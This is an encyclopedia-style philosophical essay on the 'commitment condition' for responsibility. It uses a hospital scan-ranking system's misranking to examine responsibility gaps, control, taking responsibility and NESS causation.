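# Must a person be affected by an outcome, or involved in it, to be responsible for it?

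## What it means to be responsible for an outcome, and what the commitment condition adds

In ethics and law, responsibility relates an agent, usually a person but sometimes an institution, to something the agent did or something that happened. Calling someone responsible for an accident may mean that she caused it, had the job of preventing it, has to explain it, deserves blame for it or must pay for it. Each claim needs its own grounds, which philosophers have disagreed about since Aristotle. The commitment condition, a proposal about one of these grounds, holds that a person can be responsible for an outcome, or take responsibility for it, only if it affects her or she was involved in it.

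Such proposals are worth examining because the usual grounds for responsibility are often hard to find when an automated system does harm. Suppose a hospital uses a learning system (software that extracts its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them) to rank incoming scans by urgency. The system ranks one scan far too low. The radiologist works down the list in order and reaches that scan late, so the patient gets treatment too late. Nobody was careless. The hospital bought an approved product, the maker had tested it properly, and the radiologist followed the hospital's protocol. Is anyone responsible for what happened to the patient?

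### Senses of responsibility

The answer depends on which sense of "responsible" is meant. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished the main senses in 1968, and many later lists derive from his, including the one for cases involving machines in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023).

Causal responsibility is the simplest kind. A person is causally responsible for an outcome if she was one of its causes, even if she was not the only or main one. Storms and software can also be causes, so being a cause doesn't settle who should apologise or pay. The late treatment had many causes, including the ranking, the order in which the radiologist read, and the hospital director's decision to buy the system.

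Forward-looking responsibility concerns what has not happened yet. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, van de Poel and Sand (2023) treat it as an obligation to see to it that something comes about. Following the political philosopher Robert Goodin, they take this to mean that the agent satisfies herself that some process will bring the result about, checks now and then that the process is still working, and steps in when it stops. In their example, the director of a public transport company must see to it that passengers travel safely, so she hires qualified drivers, buys safe vehicles and has them inspected. If a storm then kills a passenger, she has still met her obligation, which was to run a process that works in normal circumstances, not to guarantee safety whatever happens. The hospital director has a similar obligation to patients who need urgent scans. A patient can therefore come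 to harm even though everyone with a forward-looking responsibility has met it.

Answerability looks back. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, defines an answerable person as someone whom others can intelligibly ask for the reasons behind her conduct. An eyewitness can describe what happened, but an answerable person has to say what she saw in acting as she did, and sometimes she owes this to the people she harmed. Van de Poel and Sand call much the same thing accountability, and they have a neat example of how little it presupposes. You are talking to someone and suddenly slap her. She asks why. You explain that you have a condition that causes seizures, which clears you of blame, but she was right to ask. A reasonable suspicion that you had control was enough. (Porter and colleagues use "accountability" for something closer to deserving blame, so the word is a poor guide across authors.)

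Kiener applies answerability to more cases than most philosophers would. One is Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Kiener holds that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. Drivers have such an obligation, so this driver owes the family an answer, even if he can say only that he did his best and it was not enough. David Shoemaker disagrees because he thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the accident reflects nothing about the driver's. Kiener replies that a driver who shrugged the death off as bad luck would wrong the family, and that an obligation to answer explains why. He presents this as an inference to the best explanation and concedes that it is not conclusive. He seems right that the shrug would wrong the family, but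 the wrong could be explained in other ways, such as a failure of compassion.

A person is blameworthy when she is a fitting target of blame. As van de Poel and Sand point out, she can be blameworthy even when nobody blames her and blaming her would do no good. Liability, by contrast, is a duty to compensate or repair, or exposure to a penalty. In common-law countries, a negligence claim requires that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. But people and companies can also be legally liable without fault. Under strict product liability, a maker may have to pay for a defective product it made carefully, and under vicarious liability, an employer pays for an employee's wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether moral liability can also exist without fault. Hart tied it to blame, while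 Tony Honoré thought that causing the harm could sometimes suffice.

### Being responsible, being held responsible and taking responsibility

Being responsible for an outcome, in any of these senses, is different from being held responsible for it, and mismatches between the two are common enough to cause real injustice. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the safety driver pleaded guilty. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver had been negligent, but they object that she alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures. They have the same worry about clinicians. A doctor who acts on a faulty recommendation is the last person in a long chain and the easiest to sue, so she may become a "liability sink" for mistakes that other people built into the system.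 The radiologist in the scan case is in that position, and the hospital board's anger is poor evidence that she deserves the way it treats her.

Van de Poel and Sand describe taking responsibility as attributing responsibility for something to oneself. The phrase covers two different acts. When the hospital director announces that she takes responsibility for the delay, she may only be acknowledging what others could already attribute to her. Someone to whom nobody could attribute any responsibility would have to create a new one by the announcement. Van de Poel and Sand think that people do sometimes create responsibilities in this way, at least forward-looking ones, and that the requirements are looser than those for attributing responsibility to somebody else. Either act can fail, because a speaker can be mistaken about what she was answerable for or claim a responsibility that is not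 hers to take.

### The usual conditions for blame

Blame has the strictest conditions. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) lists five that philosophers have defended as necessary: moral agency, causality, knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing. So the agent must be able to understand and act on moral reasons. She must have caused the harm by an act or an omission, and she must have known, or been able to know, what her conduct might lead to. She must have acted freely, a condition many writers call control. She must also have done something wrong, since people can cause harm while doing everything they should. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gives the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. If she drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault, she is blameless for the damage.

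Arguments about machines rely mostly on two of these five, control and knowledge, which are also the oldest. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, traces both to Aristotle, who required that an action have its origin in the agent and that the agent not be ignorant of what she is doing. Sand's version of the control condition, which he and van de Poel adopt, reads: "People are blameworthy only for things within their control".

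Van de Poel and Sand follow John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza in distinguishing two kinds of control. Regulative control is the power to do otherwise. Guidance control is weaker. It requires that the action come from the agent's own capacity to respond to reasons, even if she had no alternative. Fischer and Ravizza think that guidance control is enough for blame. For outcomes, they add that what happens must depend, in the right way, on what the agent does. Nobody has quite managed to state what "the right way" is, but the general idea is clear enough for the scan case. The radiologist had guidance control over her reading. Her control over the delay is more doubtful. The outcome would have been different if she had ignored the ranking, but she had no reason to ignore it that morning rather than any other.

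### Why learning systems strain them

Computers made these conditions hard to apply well before machine learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts the case of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The software had errors, but the machine was also poorly tested, its interface was bad, its reliability was exaggerated and accident reports were not followed up properly. One operator missed an important error message because she had grown used to cryptic ones, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which several people contribute to a harm but no one's contribution seems large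 enough to justify blaming them for it.

In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that learning systems add a difficulty of their own. *Find the Gap* attributes it to the systems acting with little or no supervision in real time and adapting their behaviour to the environment in which they work. In *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?*, Kiener explains how this reduces people's control and knowledge. They have less control because a system may run too fast for anyone to intervene, and because learning shapes the rules by which it runs. People do decide whether to use it, but Kiener suggests that if that decision was justified, having taken the risk may not be enough to make them responsible for the bad result. They have less knowledge because nobody can follow a decision through the more than 20 million parameters (adjustable numbers) of an image-recognition network such as Google's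 Inception v3, and because some systems go on changing after release. A hospital can avoid that last problem by buying a system with fixed parameters, though it would still be unable to interpret them.

Whether the hospital director meets the knowledge condition depends on how specific her foresight has to be. She could foresee that the system would misplace *some* scan, since no ranking is perfect, but not that it would misplace this one. If general foresight is enough, anyone who deploys an imperfect machine meets the condition, but if it must be more specific, almost nobody does. Neither reading is obviously right, and much of the disagreement about machines and blame comes from this question.

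In 2007 Robert Sparrow made an argument by elimination, summarised in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024). If an autonomous system causes some outcome, the responsibility must lie with its developers, its user or the system itself. Often it cannot lie with the developers or the user, because neither controls what the system does, and holding a machine morally responsible makes no sense. So nobody is responsible, yet the outcome looks like something for which somebody ought to be. This mismatch is what makes it a *responsibility gap*. Nobody is responsible for a lightning strike either, but people do not look for a culprit after one. When AI agents deal with one another, even more parties contribute to an outcome, and *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the possibility that a decision cannot be causally traced back to any particular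 human.

Several philosophers reject the conclusion. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* reports Daniel Tigard's argument that either the harm traces back to some human, who is then responsible, or it does not, and the demand for a responsible person was misplaced. The second half is the weak point, because a patient's family might accept that nobody is responsible and still complain that the hospital should not have set things up so that nobody would be. Sven Nyholm disputes a different premise. He holds that what a machine does is often something it does together with its human supervisors, much as an adult and a child can act as a pair with the adult in charge. This works well for a supervised car, but less well for a radiologist whose only supervision consists in reading scans in the order in which they arrive.

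Kiener concludes that if answerability requires no fault, then the engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users behind an autonomous vehicle may all be answerable for its accidents, which leaves too many answerable people rather than a gap. His argument and Sparrow's are surprisingly compatible because they concern different senses of "responsibility". A gap is most plausible for blame, which requires control, knowledge and fault, and much less plausible for answerability. Whether there is a gap in liability depends on the rule a legal system adopts.

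### The commitment condition

If there is a gap, at least in blame, one response is that somebody could take responsibility for the harm even though she did not control it. The commitment condition limits who can do this. In its working form, a person can be responsible for an outcome, or take responsibility for it, only if she is affected by it or involved in it. She is affected, and so a stakeholder, if she stands to gain or lose by the outcome. She is involved if the outcome is linked to what she did, decided or was charged with.

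The cases of six people help show what the condition permits. The hospital director chose the ranking system and runs the department that uses it. The hospital now faces a claim, and her job may depend on the result. The radiologist followed the ranking and will have to sit through an inquiry, but she has little else to lose. An engineer wrote part of the ranking software, then left the maker for another line of work and kept no shares. An investor bought shares in the maker on the open market after the system went on sale, and has never had a say in what the company does. The patient had the scan. A stranger who read about the delay in a newspaper publicly says that he takes responsibility for it.

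| | Affected | Not affected |
|---|---|---|
| Involved | Hospital director; radiologist (only slightly affected) | Engineer who has since left the maker |
| Not involved | Investor in the maker; patient | Stranger who offers to take responsibility |

A person meets the condition by being affected, involved or both, which covers every cell except the one at the bottom right. This makes the condition easier to meet than either half alone, and harder to refute. The engineer has no stake, but she would not be a counterexample if she were responsible, because she was involved. Only a person who is responsible without being affected or involved would refute the condition.

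Defenders of the commitment condition claim that it is necessary for responsibility. It cannot also be sufficient, because the patient meets it. No one is more affected by his late treatment than he is, but it would be absurd to conclude that he is responsible for it. If anything, he is one of the people Coeckelbergh calls responsibility patients, to whom the responsible agents owe their reasons. Douglas et al. (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, describe the same asymmetry. Stakeholders differ in their power to decide about a system, in their exposure to its risks and in whether they benefit, and those who decide are responsible for the risks their decisions impose on the others. On that picture, responsibility follows the rows of the table, and the columns mainly show who is entitled to complain. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) also defines responsibility without reference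 to stakes, by whether an agent's degree of *involvement* in bringing something about warrants praise or blame. The "affected" half of the condition therefore needs more defence than the "involved" half.

The commitment condition is independent of the control condition. The patient is affected by the delay but had no control over it. Williams's lorry driver was involved in the child's death because he caused it, but he did not control it in any sense that would support blame. Conversely, a passer-by who sees someone drowning may be fully able to save him, although she has no stake in his life and did nothing to put him in the water. Most people would say that she is responsible for helping. Whether this refutes the commitment condition depends on whether being the only person there counts as involvement, which the working form leaves open. The working form also doesn't specify how large a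 stake must be, so someone could dispute whether the radiologist belongs in the "Affected" column. She meets the condition either way, because she was involved.

The commitment condition adds nothing to the five conditions for blame, because blame already requires that the person caused the harm, and anyone who caused it was involved in it. The condition can make a difference only for kinds of responsibility that do not require a causal link. Forward-looking responsibility is one of these, because a person can have a duty to others to fix a problem she had no part in causing. Taking responsibility may be another, and the stranger's case is relevant here because he is the only one of the six whom the condition rules out. If his announcement does not make him responsible, the condition may explain why. But perhaps such an announcement could make him responsible, and this one failed only because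 nobody has reason to believe he will act on it.

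## Taking responsibility for what one does not control

The stranger's claim to be responsible for the late scan is hard to defend because he never had any control over the delay and it has already happened. Van de Poel and Sand can help him only with the lack of control. They argue that a person can take responsibility for something outside her control, as long as it lies in the future and she can reasonably expect to gain some control over it. They have in mind people such as Greta Thunberg, Nelson Mandela and Martin Luther King, who committed themselves to a cause without first working out how much of the outcome was up to them.

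Philosophers usually ask what an agent could control and limit her responsibility to that. Van de Poel and Sand think that a person sometimes takes on a responsibility first and then has to gain the control she needs to meet it. Their argument depends on what "control" means, and they take their account of it from the literature on blame, where philosophers have done most of their work on control.

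### Control over an outcome

Guidance control, which does not require the power to do otherwise, is easier to define for an action than for an outcome, because other people and natural events also help produce outcomes. Fischer and Ravizza distinguish two ways of describing an outcome. A *consequence-particular* includes how the outcome came about, as in "I killed the mayor". A *consequence-universal* is the fact that the outcome occurred, however it came about, as in "someone or something killed the mayor", which would also be true if lightning had killed the mayor.

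A person has guidance control over a consequence-particular if she has guidance control over some action and can reasonably be expected to believe that the consequence will or may follow from it. For a consequence-universal, the outcome must also be responsive to her action. It is responsive if it would have been different had she moved differently, assuming that the same kind of process ran and that no other potential cause, such as the lightning, intervened.

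The test gives the wrong answer in a case that Gunnar Björnsson devised. Three people, each unaware of the others, pour a chemical into a lake. Two doses are enough to poison it. If any one of them had not poured, the other two doses would still have poisoned the lake, so the outcome did not depend on what any one person did. On Fischer and Ravizza's test, nobody controlled the poisoning, so nobody is to blame for it. Van de Poel and Sand think it clearly wrong to say that none of the three is responsible.

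They suggest asking instead whether the agent's action makes the difference in at least one possible scenario. In this case it does, because if A and B pour and C does not, the poisoning depends on each of them, and the same is true of the other pairs. But they worry that this test is too weak. It leaves out how the outcome actually came about, and it seems to put climate change under each individual's control, since anyone's emissions would push the total past a threshold in some scenario. They conclude that the right test lies somewhere between the two.

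Some cases involving machines remain open because the two tests disagree about them. Suppose three heads of department at the hospital separately asked for the ranking system, and two requests were enough for the hospital to buy it. Fischer and Ravizza's test implies that none of the three controlled the purchase, while the weaker test implies that all of them did. Both tests imply that the radiologist controlled whether the patient was treated in time, since he would have been if she had opened his scan first. If she is blameless, it is because nobody could have expected her to know that.

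Liability doesn't always require control over the harm. Van de Poel and Sand return to the person whose seizure makes him slap someone, and suppose that the slap seriously hurts her. He ought to help her and call a doctor even though he had no control over the slap, but only once he has regained control of himself.

### Control over what has not happened yet

Forward-looking responsibility also depends on what a person can still do at the time in question, even if that time is in the past. If someone asks today whether the hospital director had a forward-looking responsibility last year for getting urgent scans read in time, the answer depends on what she could still do before the delay.

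What sort of control did she need? Since her obligation was only to run a process that works in normal circumstances, she did not need a spare process for every way in which the main one could fail. That would amount to regulative control, as van de Poel and Sand point out. As a first approximation, they say that others can attribute a forward-looking responsibility to an agent if she meets two conditions:

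- She knows at least one feasible process that leads to the outcome.
- She can monitor that process, and intervene in it if necessary, so that in normal circumstances it runs and produces the outcome.

So the agent needs guidance control over her monitoring and interventions, and the outcome must respond to them. She can be blamed for the outcome only if she could have prevented it in at least some circumstances, and she can have forward-looking responsibility for it only if she could bring it about in at least some.

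Learning systems threaten this kind of control much less than they threaten control over single results. Nobody at the hospital can trace how the software ranked a particular scan, but the director doesn't have to. She could ask a second radiologist to check the low-ranked scans every few hours, and stop using the system if too many of them turned out to be urgent. The radiologist who has to follow the protocol, and has no say in changing it, can't make either of these decisions.

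In a note, Van de Poel and Sand add two limits, both from Mark Alfano and Philip Robichaud. Attributing a forward-looking responsibility to someone can be inappropriate because the person attributing it lacks the authority to do so, or because the responsibility would demand too great a sacrifice.

### Taking on a responsibility that nobody could assign

Van de Poel and Sand think that the conditions for taking responsibility differ from those for attributing it to somebody else, even if taking responsibility is just attributing it to oneself. They think a person can ask not only what others could reasonably attribute to her, but also what she feels responsible for or wants to take responsibility for. Her answer to the second question can include more than anyone could demand of her.

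Their main example is a woman who worries about traffic in her neighbourhood. She knows that traffic lights, speed bumps or lower speed limits would help, but she cannot introduce any of them. It would be unreasonable for anyone else to make her responsible for safe streets, because that is a job for civil servants or the city council. But suppose that they fail to act, and that she is upset enough to take responsibility for the problem herself. She might put up warning signs, organise her neighbours or run for the council. On van de Poel and Sand's view, she can reasonably take this responsibility before she has the control to meet it, under a set of conditions like these:

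- She reasonably believes that she knows, or can come to know, at least one feasible process that leads to the outcome.
- There are supervisory actions through which she can monitor that process and intervene in it.
- The outcome, by way of that process, responds to those actions.
- She reasonably believes that she has guidance control over those actions, or can acquire it.

Oddly, the conditions on knowledge and control require only reasonable belief, while the supervisory actions must actually exist and the outcome must actually respond to them. If she reasonably believes that a seat on the council would let her fix the streets, but the council has no power over them, she fails the conditions through no fault of her own. It seems harsh to say she was unreasonable to take the responsibility. The simplest repair would be to make all four conditions about reasonable belief, which seems compatible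 with van de Poel and Sand's argument.

More seriously, they may not have shown that anyone can take responsibility for things beyond her control. They say that taking responsibility in advance still presumes that "one is in control of being able to obtain the required control". So they keep the control condition but apply it to the means of influencing the outcome rather than to the outcome itself. Nobody can take responsibility for preventing a volcanic eruption, because nobody has any prospect of acquiring control over it. They consider going further and allowing a "responsibility to try" where control may never come. They think this is defensible for climate change, where a wholehearted effort improves the chances of success and often moves other people to join in, but they reject it for a patient whom doctors have no way of saving.

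### Where the commitment condition differs

Van de Poel and Sand do not use the phrase "commitment condition" in their chapter, and they do not mention a stake in any of their conditions. They do call taking responsibility a "voluntary commitment", but they mean that a person binds herself by taking responsibility. The commitment condition concerns what must be true of her before she does so.

Van de Poel and Sand's examples could still mislead a reader into thinking that they accept the commitment condition, because the people in them are all affected by the outcomes they take responsibility for. The woman in the traffic case presumably uses the streets she wants to make safer. Mandela lived under apartheid and King under segregation, and Thunberg will live with the climate she campaigns about. But their argument does not depend on anyone being affected. A retired road engineer in another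 country, who has never visited the neighbourhood and reads about it online, could meet all four of their conditions without being affected or involved. She could know what would make the streets safe, follow the accident figures, and reasonably believe that she can persuade the council to listen to her. If the four conditions are enough, the commitment condition is false of forward-looking responsibility that people take on themselves.

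One could save the condition by saying that the engineer becomes involved as soon as she starts writing to the council. This makes the condition true but empty, since anyone who takes responsibility for something and acts on it would then meet it. The same thing can happen with stakes. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Dennett* (2011), a blog post on Daniel Dennett's view of responsibility, roughly defines taking responsibility as being willing to do the work, being willing to be accountable for success or failure, and identifying with the outcome. Someone who takes responsibility for a conference will feel proud if it goes well and disappointed if it fails, because she now judges herself partly by the result. The post leaves open whether all three elements are necessary. But if identifying with the outcome counts as having a stake in it, people can give themselves a stake just by taking responsibility,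 and even the stranger with the newspaper could do it. The commitment condition can exclude people only if it requires a stake or a link that they had before taking responsibility.

### An argument for requiring a prior stake or link

Van de Poel and Sand give no argument for such a requirement. But a defender could build one on their view of what taking responsibility involves:

1. Taking responsibility for an outcome puts a person under an obligation to see to it, and to acquire whatever control she needs in order to do so.
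2. An obligation binds a person only if she has a reason to meet it that does not disappear when she loses interest.
3. Saying that she takes responsibility does not by itself give her such a reason.
4. Being affected by the outcome or involved in it gives her such a reason, and nothing else does.
5. So a person can take responsibility for an outcome only if it already affects her or she was already involved in it.

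But promises seem to do what words cannot do if premise 3 is true. If you promise to feed your neighbour's cat, you have a reason to feed it even if you dislike the cat and had nothing to do with its hunger. Van de Poel and Sand say that the moral status of taking responsibility is "somewhat similar" to that of promising. If taking responsibility also binds people as a promise does, premise 3 is false, and so is the claim in premise 4 that nothing else can supply the reason.

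The defender could reply that a promise needs somebody to receive it. Your neighbour heard you and is relying on you, whereas the engineer may have made her decision alone. This is a reasonable reply, but it narrows the conclusion to undertakings that nobody else has accepted. A stake also doesn't always give someone a lasting reason to care about an outcome. The investor in the maker of the ranking system can sell his shares tomorrow and lose his reason to care about late scans, whereas the engineer will always have written part of the software. So even if the argument works for unaccepted undertakings, it supports involvement much better than it supports being affected.

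If premise 2 is a claim about motives, that people without a stake or a link will eventually lose interest, it may well be true. But the argument would then show only that such people are less likely to keep their word, which is relevant to whether we should believe them, not to whether they can take responsibility at all.

A better case for a prior link comes from responsibility for things that have already happened. *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* defends a power to make oneself responsible for something for which one would not otherwise have been responsible. Philosophers call this kind of ability to change what one owes a normative power. The paper uses it to explain common intuitions about events in the *penumbra* of a person's agency, the area around what she clearly does herself. The penumbra includes the acts of some people close to her and, arguably,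 consequences of her own actions that she regrets although she was not at fault, as with Bernard Williams's lorry driver. A parent can take responsibility for a window his child broke, but a passer-by can't do so by saying the same words. If the power reaches only as far as the penumbra, using it requires a prior link. In any case, the words alone are not enough, because the paper also sets out background conditions for having the power at all.

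However, links may matter by degree. *Moral Entanglement*, which deals with responsibility for what other agents or autonomous systems bring about, distinguishes three senses of taking responsibility: accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling obligations. Which sense fits depends on how closely the person is entangled with the event. This would explain why it is generous for the stranger to offer to help pay for the patient's care, but would be bizarre for him to admit fault. The commitment condition treats both as taking responsibility, so it must allow both or forbid both.

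### What the undertaking adds to the words

If the traffic campaigner really has taken responsibility, she has obligations she didn't have before she spoke. Van de Poel and Sand identify two, to see to it that the streets become safe and to increase her control until she can do so. Both may be demanding. She has to learn how the city makes decisions about roads, which takes evenings she could have spent on her other obligations. If she wins a seat on the council, she will also have responsibilities unrelated to traffic.

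Control and responsibility can therefore increase each other. Van de Poel and Sand give the large-scale example of geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. It might give humanity the control it needs to take responsibility for climate change, but it could also create new risks that nobody controls. They also quote Ezio Di Nucci's paradox of control, that people sometimes have to hand control to software to get more of it. Suppose, for example, that the hospital director took responsibility for getting urgent scans read in time and bought the ranking system to do so. She gained control over the queue as a whole by giving up control over each scan's place in it.

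Van de Poel and Sand don't say to whom the campaigner owes her new obligations, and the comparison with promising answers this only in part. A promise is owed to the person who receives it, and that person can release the promiser. If the campaigner tells her neighbours that she will deal with the traffic, and they drop their own petition because of it, she owes it to them to carry on. She can't withdraw just because the work bores her, although they could let her off, and she could perhaps hand the job to someone equally able. If she has only decided in private, nobody has given anything up because of her decision. She can probably change her mind, as people do about New Year's resolutions, and it is doubtful that she ever owed the work to anyone. Philosophical Disquisitions leaves public declaration out of its definition of taking responsibility, but a declaration seems to matter a good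 deal in deciding who may complain when someone quits.

When the harm is already done, it is less obvious what taking responsibility adds, because the person can no longer prevent anything. One answer comes from the philosopher John Danaher, who uses "responsibilisation" to mean facing a tragic choice, accepting responsibility for settling it in a particular way, and living with the consequences. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* extends the term to people who must choose under uncertainty they cannot remove, such as a radiologist who defers to a system whose reasoning she cannot see. Her choice to defer may not be tragic, though its result can be. Unlike philosophers who deny that there is a responsibility gap, she accepts that some responsibility is left over and takes it upon herself. She can do this without pretending to have controlled the machine because she made the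 decision to defer, whereas the stranger has no such decision to answer for.

### Beyond duty, or sometimes required

Philosophers call an act *supererogatory* if it is praiseworthy but not required. Van de Poel and Sand think that taking responsibility for things beyond one's control is usually supererogatory, citing their earlier article on responsible innovation. The campaigner deserves credit for taking responsibility for the traffic, but her neighbours did nothing wrong by staying at home.

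Calhoun's *A Social Practice Account of Responsible Persons* also distinguishes taking responsibility from what people can demand of one another. It gives accountability, compliance and taking responsibility a lecture each, and the lecture on taking responsibility starts with positive reactive attitudes, which include gratitude. This is a natural place to start because people are often grateful to those who do more than they have to. Patients also thank nurses for doing their jobs, but if the neighbours thank the campaigner and nobody would have blamed her for doing nothing, they are treating what she did as optional.

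Taking responsibility is not always admirable, though. Van de Poel and Sand again compare it with promising, which is neither good nor bad in itself. A person shouldn't promise to do something wrong or something she can't do, and even a harmless promise may be a mistake if keeping it would make her neglect other duties. They add that some things are better left uncontrolled. Someone who tries to take full charge of her happiness, for example, may be aiming directly at something that comes only as a by-product of other pursuits.

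Taking responsibility can also be required. Van de Poel and Sand argue that people should at least take the responsibilities that others could reasonably attribute to them, even if nobody does so out loud. They also draw on the political philosopher David Miller for three considerations that can create a duty to take on a new responsibility: how serious and urgent the situation is, whether the agent has or could acquire unique capabilities for dealing with it, and how she is connected with the problem. She may be to blame or liable for it, or it may fall within her authority. They doubt that having caused the problem is enough on its own, but they allow it to count alongside the other considerations.

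Their view does include something like the commitment condition here. A link to the problem helps determine when someone *must* take responsibility, but it doesn't affect whether she *can*. Suppose that other hospitals are still using the ranking software, that urgent scans are still ending up at the bottom of the list, and that the engineer who wrote part of the software knows the code better than anyone now working for the maker. Even though she has no stake, her part in writing the software, her knowledge and the danger to patients could together make it wrong for her to ignore a request for help. The investor has more at stake, but he did nothing to cause the fault and has no special ability to fix it. It is hard to see why his shares alone should give him a duty to help.

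### From taking responsibility to being held responsible

Van de Poel and Sand's argument relies on the person's own choice, so it gives others no right to choose for her. They consider a diplomat whose government assigns him to resolve the conflict in the Middle East. Alfano and Robichaud's example is Jared Kushner, and van de Poel and Sand agree that he obviously lacked the ability to do this. They hold that even when such an assignment is appropriate, it creates only a political or legal responsibility. The responsibility becomes moral when the person voluntarily accepts it, or at least accepts the task.

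That last clause needs care in workplaces. The hospital could rewrite the radiologist's contract to make her responsible for every error in the ranking, and she might sign because she needs the job. She would have accepted the task in some sense, but signing would give her no new way to detect the errors. Van de Poel and Sand's conditions offer her some protection, because she can't reasonably take responsibility for the ranking unless she believes she has or can acquire control over the supervision it needs. The hospital could meet these conditions by giving her the time and authority to check low-ranked scans. Without that, the contract only makes her the "liability sink" that Porter and colleagues warn about.

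Fischer and Ravizza think people can be held responsible only if they have taken responsibility in a more basic sense. They do this while growing up, as they come to see their actions as their own and themselves as fair targets of praise and blame. Even if this is right, it doesn't entitle others to assign someone particular responsibilities for things beyond her control. The campaigner came to see her actions as her own long before she worried about traffic, and at that time nobody could have demanded safer streets from her.

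The commitment condition could not replace the control condition when people hold one another responsible. Sand argues that anyone who gives up the control condition must find another way to explain why it is wrong to blame people for random harms or for what others do. The commitment condition explains why it would be wrong to blame the stranger for the late scan, but it cannot explain why it would be wrong to blame the patient, because he meets the condition.

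Gong (2025) proposes that when nobody seems to bear responsibility for a situation, it should go primarily to people who intentionally and voluntarily exercised some earlier control that caused the present lack of control, and who expected to benefit personally when they did so. This is stricter than the commitment condition because it requires both a link and a stake. The hospital director qualifies if she chose the system expecting it to improve her department's results and, with them, her own standing. The investor doesn't qualify because he controlled nothing, and neither does the patient, who did nothing to put the system in charge.

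Gong claims that in theory every responsibility gap contains at least one person who meets both conditions, so the gap can always be closed. That seems too strong. A volunteer might install a donated ranking system in a poor clinic without anyone involved expecting a personal benefit. One could count the volunteer's satisfaction as a personal benefit, but then the requirement would exclude almost no one who acts voluntarily. The proposal also concerns how to allocate responsibility, so it doesn't show that the people it picks out deserved blame before anyone assigned them responsibility.

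Taking responsibility can still change what others may later hold a person responsible for. If the campaigner announces that she will deal with the traffic and then quietly gives up, her neighbours can ask her why, which they couldn't have done if she had never offered. If a car then hits a child at a crossing where she could easily have had a warning sign put up, they may blame her for not doing so, but not for everything that happens on the road, because much of it was outside her control. Likewise, if the hospital director had taken responsibility for checking the low-ranked scans and then let the checks lapse, the patient's family could blame her for that. But she had not, and announcing that she takes responsibility from now on would protect only the patients who come after him.

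## Being involved in the outcome

The hospital director never promised to check the low-ranked scans, so any claim the patient's family have against her must come from her involvement in the delay. The table lists six forms of involvement, roughly in order of how much the person's own conduct contributed to the outcome.

| Link | What it consists in | Example from the scan case |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | Her act helped to produce the outcome | The radiologist, who read other scans first |
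| Enabling | She supplied the means | The engineer who wrote part of the software |
| Failing to prevent | She could have stopped it and did not | A colleague who had time to check the low-ranked scans |
| Delegating | She handed the task to whoever or whatever went wrong | The hospital director, who let software order the queue |
| Holding an office | It fell within the area her post covers | The health minister, if the hospital is public |
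| Belonging to a group | She is a member of a group that took part | A nurse on another ward |

The order is rough. One person can have several of these links at once, and a manager who delegates a dangerous task to a machine she knows is faulty is more involved than someone whose act was one of a thousand small causes.

### Deciding what counts as a cause

Lawyers usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. This "but-for" test fails when two snipers shoot someone at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. He would have died without the first shot, and he would have died without the second, so neither shot passes. The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test to deal with such cases. On this test, a cause is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions for the result. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility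 for AI Systems*, spells this out in three requirements:

- The supposed cause and the result both occurred.
- The supposed cause belongs to a set of conditions, all of which actually held, that together guarantee the result whatever else happens.
- The other members of the set do not guarantee the result without it.

The first sniper's shot is a sufficient set by itself. Without it, the set is empty and guarantees nothing. So the first shot was a cause, and by the same reasoning so was the second. The test also gives a sensible answer about Björnsson's three polluters, who were a problem for Fischer and Ravizza's account of control. The doses from A and B guarantee the poisoning whatever C does, but B's dose alone does not, so A's dose is a cause. B's and C's doses are causes for the same reason. All three polluters were involved in poisoning the lake, even if none of them controlled it.

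The late scan takes a little more work. Suppose it has this structure:

late treatment = low ranking AND reading in list order AND long queue AND no second check

All four conditions held that morning, and together they guaranteed that the treatment would be late. No three of them would have guaranteed it, so each is a cause, including the radiologist's proper habit of reading the list from the top.

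The director's purchase is harder to count as a cause. If we replace the low ranking in the set with her purchase, the set no longer guarantees a delay, because the system she bought might have ranked this scan correctly. If we put the ranking back, the set is sufficient without the purchase. The purchase fails the test either way, which is odd because that decision put the software in charge. Beckers finds this fault in an influential version of the test by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, in which actions produce outcomes directly. The natural repair is to apply the test one step at a time. The purchase, the software's settings and the features of the image together guaranteed the low ranking, and the ranking helped to guarantee the delay. So the purchase caused the delay through the ranking.

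Working step by step also shows that the engineer's involvement depends on which part of the software she wrote. Her work was a necessary element of what guaranteed the ranking if she wrote the part that scores signs of bleeding, but not if she wrote the part that prints the hospital's logo on reports. In the second case she only worked on a product that caused harm, and in neither case was the investor a cause.

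Contrary to common sense, the NESS test puts the patient in the "involved" row with the director, because his scan would not have been in the queue if he had gone to another hospital that morning. Omissions make the problem worse. "No second check" means that nobody checked, so the test also counts the hospital cook as involved, since the patient would have had his treatment in time if the cook had somehow recognised an urgent scan and raised the alarm.

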